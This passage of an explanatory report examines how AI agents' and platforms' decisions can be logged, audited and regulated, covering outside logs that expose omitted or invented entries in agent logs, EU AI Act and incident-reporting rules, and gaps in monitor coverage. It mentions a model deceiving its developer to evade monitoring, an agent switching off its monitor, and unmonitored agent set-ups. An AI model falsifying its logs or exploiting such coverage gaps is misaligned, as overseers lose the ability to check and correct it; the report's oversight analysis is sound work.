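### A record from a second writer

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by comparing the agent software's own log with a separate log they kept outside it. The outside log recorded the messages to and from the model and the programs that ran on the computer. They counted anything that appeared only in the outside log as an omission, and anything that appeared only in the agent software's log as an invention.

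They also changed one item in each of a number of records, removing it, rewriting it or adding something that never happened, and measured who noticed:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside log | 97% | 0% |

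The last row comes from a different set of runs, with 66 altered records and 84 clean ones, so the comparison with the readers is not exact. The difference is still too large for the choice of runs to explain. Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the method in the last row before the records existed, and it caught 109 of 115 further altered records.

They ran these tests in a closed environment that they controlled, where every message to the model had to pass through their log. A company's agents may use dozens of outside services, and an action that bypasses the logged routes would appear in neither record. Current practice falls far short of even the simple version. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which their own software could only add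 entries, and the other thirteen lacked even that.

### Claims that an auditor can settle

Companies are more likely to make general promises about their agents than to publish the agents' logs. Zhao and colleagues ask what an auditor would need to test one such promise, "a person approves every external email." They require four things to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

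In their constructed example, a firm's policy is that a signed-in person must approve each external email with an attachment, for a named recipient and file, before the agent sends it. The auditor then looks at the emails from March and finds four cases of interest:

| Email | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To an outside recipient | The agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway agree | Met the policy |
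| To a press address | Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the permission server holds no approval | Broke the policy |
| One with no approval on record | The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
| One missing from the agent's log | The mail gateway shows it, but people may also have used the account | Undecidable |

If the permission server's log is complete, the press email alone contradicts the promise. Even without that email, the auditor could have called the promise supported only if every email in the gateway's log had a matching approval. The click in the chat window does not count as approval because the agent's own software recorded it and nothing tied it to a particular file and recipient.

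The proof that Brandes relies on in discussing completeness explains this asymmetry. It compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent emails A and B, both approved. In the other, it also sent C without approval and never logged it. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one version and "contradicted" in the other, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log does not help, because the signature would be valid in both versions.

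The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. In the example, another team at the same firm runs the mail gateway. This arrangement is reasonable for a law firm using somebody else's agent, but less reassuring when an AI company monitors its own models, because the teams share an employer and perhaps a reason to avoid bad news.

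An "undecidable" verdict could also reward a firm for losing its logs. Zhao and colleagues propose that auditors report a lost log as a failure, separately from the verdict on the policy. That seems the right compromise, since an approval missing from a damaged record may well have existed. Whether it deters firms depends on the penalty for losing a log, and the method has not yet been tested on real agents.

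Even from a fully supported claim, an overseer would learn little about why an agent did something. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording those reasons. Each record lists a claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the tests it passed or failed, what is missing and the verdict. An agent may not make a lasting change, such as committing to a plan, until such a record exists.

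Their main example is a flood rescue. A forecasting model predicts with high confidence that a route will work, but its own scores show that it has little relevant data. The system therefore puts the plan on hold and requests a drone observation. After the observation, it adds a revised claim without deleting the old one and approves a different route. A similar rule might have stopped the beekeeper's agent from uploading the report before it had shown that a public site was an acceptable destination.

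Chang and Chang present this as a design and leave testing to future work. Brandes notes that the format's checks can confirm that its fields are consistent, but not that they are true. If the agent writes "the inspector asked for a public link" in the evidence field, the record can pass even if the inspector never asked. Brandes also finds no field for how long a decision stands or how somebody could challenge it, and says Zhao and colleagues' method does not specify what the record of a single decision should contain either.

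Developers have no common format for recording what agents do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares existing recording systems and finds none that explains how evidence, memory, messages and tools together led to an agent's answer or action. *Auditable Agents* (2026), whose framework Zhao and colleagues extend, finds that commercial-style monitoring tools do not address who was responsible for an action or what protects the evidence.

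### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a separate law from the DSA, will require some companies to keep logs, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit would normally count as high-risk, while the one that emails mite reports would not. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it at work.

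| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents | The same dates |
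| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. The later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Annex III systems had been due to comply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates in July, partly because the technical standards were late. A European standard on logging was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

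Under the same regulation, a system already on the market when the duties start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Agents change often, so many will probably lose the exemption for existing systems, but a company could argue for a long time about which update was significant.

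Article 12 is also vague about what to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent list for an agent that rejects job applicants, and it does not require hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Zhao and colleagues object that it does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

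Six months may also be too short. The Act sets that as a minimum and requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. But if an applicant learns after eight months that an agent rejected everyone with a career break, the employer could already have deleted the evidence. Other laws may require longer storage, and data protection law may require earlier deletion.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of a high-risk AI system to assign competent people to oversee it, in addition to storing its logs. If using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, deployers must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

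Someone who learns this way that an agent was involved can then use Article 86, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers most Annex III systems but excludes those for critical infrastructure. The postponement did not change its start date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that make an Annex III system "high-risk" do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably covers no systems before then.

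A log that satisfies Article 12 may not be enough for an explanation under Article 86. Suppose an agent ranks an applicant 41st of 60 and the employer interviews the top ten. An event log would record the rank, the time and the software version. The applicant would want to know what lowered the ranking, just as rejected borrowers in the United States are entitled to know why they were rejected. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The wording of Article 86 does not promise this, but it would be hard to call an explanation meaningful if it were useless for challenging the decision.

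None of these four articles requires a public database, so the logs stay with the companies unless an authority asks for them. For the systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office will be able to order companies to give it access, explain how a system works and retain relevant data. It can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. These powers bring the AI Office closer to the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability than a reader of the DSA database is, provided that the office knows which logs to ask for.

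### When a company must report an incident

Other rules skip the routine log and require a report only when something has gone badly wrong.

| Rules | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
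| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office |

California's law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by loss of control over the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

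The remaining kind of incident can occur without any harm. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that switched off its monitor during ordinary coding work might qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk rose enough. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

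New York's law defines an incident similarly but gives companies much less time to report it. With a 72-hour deadline, companies will file reports before they know what happened, so the state will depend on later corrections.

The EU's code of practice specifies the most detailed incident report. Signatories are expected to cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed and related patterns, including near misses. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The code allows two days for an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity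 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The American laws largely leave out near misses, which are most of what a working safety system produces. The blocked upload of the mite report would not be reportable in any of these places, which is sensible for one small mistake. But suppose two companies each go a year without a serious incident. One company's monitors blocked 20 attempts by agents to send confidential files to public sites, and the other's blocked 20,000. Their incident reports would be identical, though the second company depends far more on its monitors never failing.

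### How much the monitors cover

For such near misses, outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose about their own monitoring. The fullest recent account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), describes four automated layers for monitoring the company's internal agents. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated stage continues the investigation. People then decide how to respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic for anything the monitors missed.

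SecurityBrief New Zealand reported an earlier OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of the traffic from the company's internal coding agents was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. In standard set-ups, the monitor received the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and sent people only the cases that appeared problematic. Outside testing later in the year found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. In its October account, the company said it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

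Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor checks. A monitor with high coverage can still miss much of the misconduct in the activity it checks. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, of which 500 involve serious misconduct and 1,000 are unmonitored. If the misconduct is spread evenly, the unmonitored tasks would include an average of one case every two months. A monitor that recognises 80% of the misconduct in the tasks it checks would miss about 100 cases every month.

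Misconduct may not be spread evenly across tasks, though. Custom set-ups might also have looser permissions, and if 50 of the 500 cases occurred there, the uncovered 0.1% of tasks would account for more than a third of all missed cases. A coverage figure also depends on a count of all activity, including unmonitored activity. If an engineer starts an agent on a spare machine, its activity may be missing from both the monitored traffic and the total, so it would not lower the coverage percentage.

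## Ways to keep records from becoming boilerplate

Nobody can read millions of detailed records, so whoever designs a log has to choose what to record in detail. A company could keep a short record of every decision, keep a full record of a random sample, or publish no log and let an outside auditor inspect its systems.

### Three designs and what each misses

The DSA database is a flawed example of a short record of every decision. A better record would contain only what software can fill in truthfully at the moment of the decision, such as the rule, the deciding component, the time and a case number. Because such a log covers every decision, outsiders can count decisions, look up a single case and notice sudden changes. For example, Tessa and colleagues found that LinkedIn, which mostly restricted advertisements at the time, restricted mainly illegitimate job offers on 8 May 2024. Two days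 later TikTok suspended accounts in bulk, but its entries were so generic that the researchers couldn't explain the surge. It is also impossible to tell from short records like these whether the suspensions were right.

The company would keep everything a reviewer needs for a random sample of a few thousand decisions: the content, the rule, the evidence, a test of the stated reason and the result of any appeal. The sample should include decisions to leave a post up or answer a question, so that reviewers can count mistakes in both directions. Someone outside the company should choose the cases after the decisions are made, or staff may take more care over the ones they expect a reviewer to read. Even a perfect sample will miss most rare events, and it does not help a user whose removed post is not in it.

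An outside auditor can read private messages, question staff and inspect software without publishing anything. Zalando's auditor found missing decisions this way. But the public has to trust the auditor, and X's auditor approved a log that contradicted the company's own report. With yearly audits and no public log, a fault that researchers might have found in a week could go unnoticed for months.

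The designs work better together. An outsider draws the sample from the short log, reviewers use the sample to estimate error rates, and the auditor checks the company's systems for decisions missing from the log. The company must also record every rare, severe event in full, whether or not it falls in the sample. For an AI company, these events might include reporting a user to the police or an agent exposing confidential data. The company would have a reason to classify borderline events as minor, so the auditor should also read cases that fell just short of the definition. An event that nobody noticed will still have no full record.

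### How many cases to read

Suppose an overseer expects about 2% of decisions to be wrong and wants to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. The number of randomly chosen cases to read is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate and d is the margin. The 1.96 sets the confidence level: about 95 in 100 samples of this size would give an estimate within the margin. With p = 0.02 and d = 0.005,

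n = 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025 ≈ 3,010

An overseer needs about 3,000 cases to get a margin of half a percentage point, whether the platform makes 100,000 decisions a month or 100 million. Getting the same margin for each of the EU's 24 official languages takes about 72,000 cases, or about 18,000 if the overseer accepts a margin of one point.

The overseer would learn very little about small languages from a single sample of 3,000. If Slovenian posts account for 0.5% of decisions, the sample would contain about 15 of them, and all 15 could be correct even if the platform got nearly one in five Slovenian cases wrong.

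That last figure comes from a rule for samples that contain no faults. If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance that none of n random cases shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean sample is still compatible with a fault rate of roughly 3/n. For 3,000 cases, that is 0.1%. In the earlier example of a chatbot that refuses 2.3 million requests a day, a fault at that rate would affect 2,300 refusals daily.

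The rule for severe events follows from the same arithmetic. If agents carry out a million tasks a month and expose confidential files in ten of them, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of including any of those ten.

These margins account only for chance in which cases are sampled. If reviewers catch every real mistake but also wrongly fault one in 100 correct decisions, a true error rate of 2% will look like about 3%, however many cases they read. Two people should therefore read at least part of the sample independently, especially since the legal assistants who matched TikTok's statements to its policies often disagreed.

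### Safeguards for the records themselves

A useful reason names not only the rule but also the detail of the case that triggered it. In the 2023 statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined, Booking.com cited the same contractual ground, article 1F of its terms, every time. For the beekeeper, one field could hold rule 4.2 and another the instruction to burn pine needles. The company should also write the reason when it makes the decision, because a reason written later may be a rationalisation. Brandes built an automatic check that by default flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision it describes. The check relies on the record's own timestamps, so a false timestamp would defeat it.

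**Fields that fit the decision.** Ranucci and colleagues propose different forms for different types of service, with more required fields and wording taken from the platforms' own rules. They point to Wikipedia, whose policies their model matched to only two of the DSA form's 14 specific categories. The model was unreliable, but an encyclopedia and a clothes shop plausibly need different categories. AI services also need fields suited to each type of decision. The record of a refusal should identify the component that refused, and the record of a halted agent should state what the agent had already done. A shared core of fields would keep the totals comparable.

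Making fields compulsory is only a partial remedy. Tessa and colleagues found that platforms always filled the required fields but made little use of the optional ones. However, Brandes writes that requiring a field ensures only that something is entered, not that it answers the question. In a test record, Brandes emptied all 19 fields that answered any of the ten questions, and the record still passed the format's basic check.

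Companies can publish totals that someone else can also count. For AI services, a second record sometimes already exists. OpenAI, for example, publishes the number of child sexual abuse reports it makes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which can count the reports it receives. Refusals are harder to check because only the company and the user see them, but volunteers could keep copies of their own chats for comparison.

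Software can also catch simpler errors before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. In its report for late 2025, TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven languages, and X listed more English-speaking moderators than it listed moderators in total. An automatic check would have rejected both errors, but it would have accepted a false number in the right format.

An overseer can submit cases with a known right answer, then check both the decision and the record of it. Jugendschutz.net's tests of German complaints worked partly this way, because the organisation knew the posts were illegal. For a chatbot, the test set might contain 150 questions about avoiding toxic fumes and 150 about producing them. If all 300 produced matching log entries, the share of missing entries could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3/n rule. Zhao and colleagues propose planting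 known violations to test claims about agents. Such tests are informative only if the company cannot recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

**Appeal results.** If the decision and the appeal share a case number, a reader can see that the company reversed the beekeeper's removal. The company can also calculate how often it reverses removals made for each standard reason. If it reverses 5% of appealed removals for "selling tobacco" and 60% for "promoting a smoking product", engineers know which classifier to examine first, even though people who appeal are not typical of all users.

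*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that objections logged only after the fact show that the organisation heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything. An appeal entry should therefore record when the objection was made and when the decision took effect.

**Different access for different readers.** The person affected, the public and a regulator do not need the same record. For the beekeeper's question about oxalic acid, access could work like this:

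| Reader | What they see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The beekeeper | The rule, the part of the question that led to the refusal, and the route of appeal | Correct a misunderstanding |
| The public | The rule, the type of event and the result of the appeal, without the question | Count refusals and reversals |
| An approved researcher | The question without the user's name, plus similar questions that the service answered | Test for equal treatment |
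| A regulator or auditor | Everything, including classifier scores and test results | Check whether the stated reason was the real one |

The DSA already separates the statement sent to the user from the public entry. Brandes notes that nobody has settled which questions readers must still be able to answer from a public record once the private evidence is gone.

Deleting too much can defeat the purpose of keeping records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British police force's face recognition system that deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. A better compromise would be to keep such material for a limited time and give only auditors access. The tier of access for researchers also needs enforcement, since Ranucci and colleagues report that access under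 Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has been unreliable.

### Finding template text

Boilerplate is easier to recognise across a million records than in one. The simplest method is to replace names, numbers and dates with blanks, then calculate what share of records use the most common texts. Kaushal and colleagues found Facebook's and Instagram's stock sentences just by counting distinct entries.

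Near-copies need a measure of similarity. One option is to divide the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

| Text | Words shared with the top row | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because the post promotes a tobacco product to young people | – | – |
| Removed because the post promotes an alcohol product to young people | 9 of 13 | 69% |
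| Removed because it tells readers to light the smoker with pine needles | 4 of 19 | 21% |

Analysts can search for copied text in very large collections of records. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* reports that aligning whole texts is accurate but takes a lot of computation, and that counting shared words is a looser alternative. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by the same author and half from notes by other people.

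They concluded that copying on that scale is probably an adaptation to the job, not just carelessness. Some repetition is correct. A patient's allergy should appear in the same words every time, and 500 uploads of the same terrorist video should get the same explanation. Standard wording can also help readers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, which draws on 23,828 fund prospectuses, argues that a departure from standard language is more informative when the rest stays the same.

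That argument works when the same words describe the same facts. Facebook used its sentence for every kind of post it restricted, so readers learned nothing from the repetition. Analysts should use a similarity score to find groups of records, then read a sample of the cases behind each common text. A company can keep one sentence for 500 copies of a video, but it needs at least three if that sentence covers cigars, candles and bee smokers.

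In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analysed all 60,127 intensive-care notes in their collection for copied content. They then checked a random 180 by hand for clinical accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can reduce boilerplate. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) examined the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies outside the United States and found less boilerplate after countries made common accounting standards compulsory. The same may not hold for decision logs, because most have no readers comparable to the investors who read annual reports with money at stake.

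### Reasons written by a language model

A company could quickly eliminate repeated sentences by using a language model to write each reason. One user might read "This post encourages smoking" and another "We removed material that presents tobacco favourably." The two sentences have no words in common, so their similarity is 0%, yet neither contains a fact about the post.

A matching test would show whether recorded reasons are specific to each decision. A reviewer gets ten removed posts from the same category, along with the ten reasons for removal in random order, and tries to match them. Random guessing produces one correct match on average. If reviewers do no better than that, the reasons are boilerplate, even if their wording varies.

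The company might respond by telling the model to mention a detail from every post. Reviewers could then match "The post describes burning pine needles" to the right case, but the classifier may have reacted only to the word "smoker". The stated reason would then be specific but false. That may be worse for the beekeeper than a stock sentence, because an appeal explaining the pine needles wouldn't address the word that triggered the decision.

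### The reader test

A better test is whether a reader can tell from the record alone what would have changed the decision. This test reflects what researchers call counterfactual simulatability, the idea that a good explanation should help people predict what a system would do if the facts were different.

In the beekeeper's case, suppose the classifier reacts only to the word "smoker". A tester edits the post in three ways and runs each version through the software, while a reader predicts the results from the record:

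| Edit | Actual result | Prediction from "text promoting a smoking product" | Prediction from "the word 'smoker' triggered the classifier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "smoker" with "smoke can" | Stays up | Removed | Stays up |
| Explain that the smoker calms bees | Removed | Stays up | Removed |
| Delete the pine needles | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The reader given the plausible but false reason gets one prediction right, while the reader given the true reason gets all three. The test can catch false reasons as well as vague ones, which no automatic check of a single record can do. To measure how much the reason contributes, testers should collect predictions first without it and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this two-step method for models' explanations.

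Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) carried out the experimental half of this on AI models in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts and sampled the responses again. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The names had misled the model, and a record that included both results would let any reader see that.

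They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI system predict the effect of such edits. None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone. They thought even their own written explanations, which drew on the experiments, were often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases. A log should therefore keep the results of the reruns, not just a sentence about them.

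Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, so testing a sample of 3,000 decisions would cost $3,000 to $6,000. Cheaper models produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price.

How well people can use such records is less certain. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, and the explanations did help when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question. But they raised confidence much more than accuracy, so anyone who judges a log by asking users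 whether its reasons seem clear could overestimate how well it helps them predict the system's decisions.

The test has limits. Moderators who remember the original post cannot judge an edited version afresh, so other moderators would have to judge it. Long answers are also hard to test. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that no explanation lets a reader predict the exact wording of a summary. For a chatbot's partial answer, the tester could ask a narrower question, such as whether the reply would still leave out the temperature. A record that lets readers predict a classifier's decisions would also help people evade the classifier, so some of the tests belong in the regulator's tier.

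### How record-keeping changes behaviour

Records also affect the people who make them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Staff had changed their behaviour in 22 cases. One respondent described colleagues becoming more careful when they recorded orders and customer details.

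But 23 respondents said that employees had pushed back or tried to avoid the system. Some colleagues became depressed or less active, and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another had seen people change information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. This amounts to falsifying records, but it is a single account. Chappidi and colleagues discuss falsification as a risk but did not measure how common it is. They recruited the respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages may not hold for moderation teams or AI companies.

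Nearly half the respondents (47%) said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, which gives employees a motive to make the records look good. A company that wants honest reasons from its moderators should keep the decision log out of their appraisals. A hash chain would help only against later changes to the entries.

### What people have tested

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
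|---|---|
| Reconciling totals | Tested on eight social networks by Trujillo and colleagues, who found millions of actions missing from the log |
| Counting repeated text | Tested on the DSA database and on clinical notes, but easy to defeat with paraphrases |
| Reader test | Tested on AI models and with 28 people answering quiz questions, not on decision logs |
| Known test cases | Used on German complaints in 2016 and 2017; planting violations for agents is only a proposal |
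| A clause and a fact in every reason | AliExpress often gave specific reasons, but nobody has measured whether its sellers appealed more successfully |
| Different access for different readers | Partly in force under the DSA, with unreliable access for researchers |
| Fields fitted to the decision | Proposed only |
| Case numbers shared with appeals | Proposed only |
| Matching test for reasons written by a model | Proposed only |
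| Short log, full sample and audit together | Proposed only |
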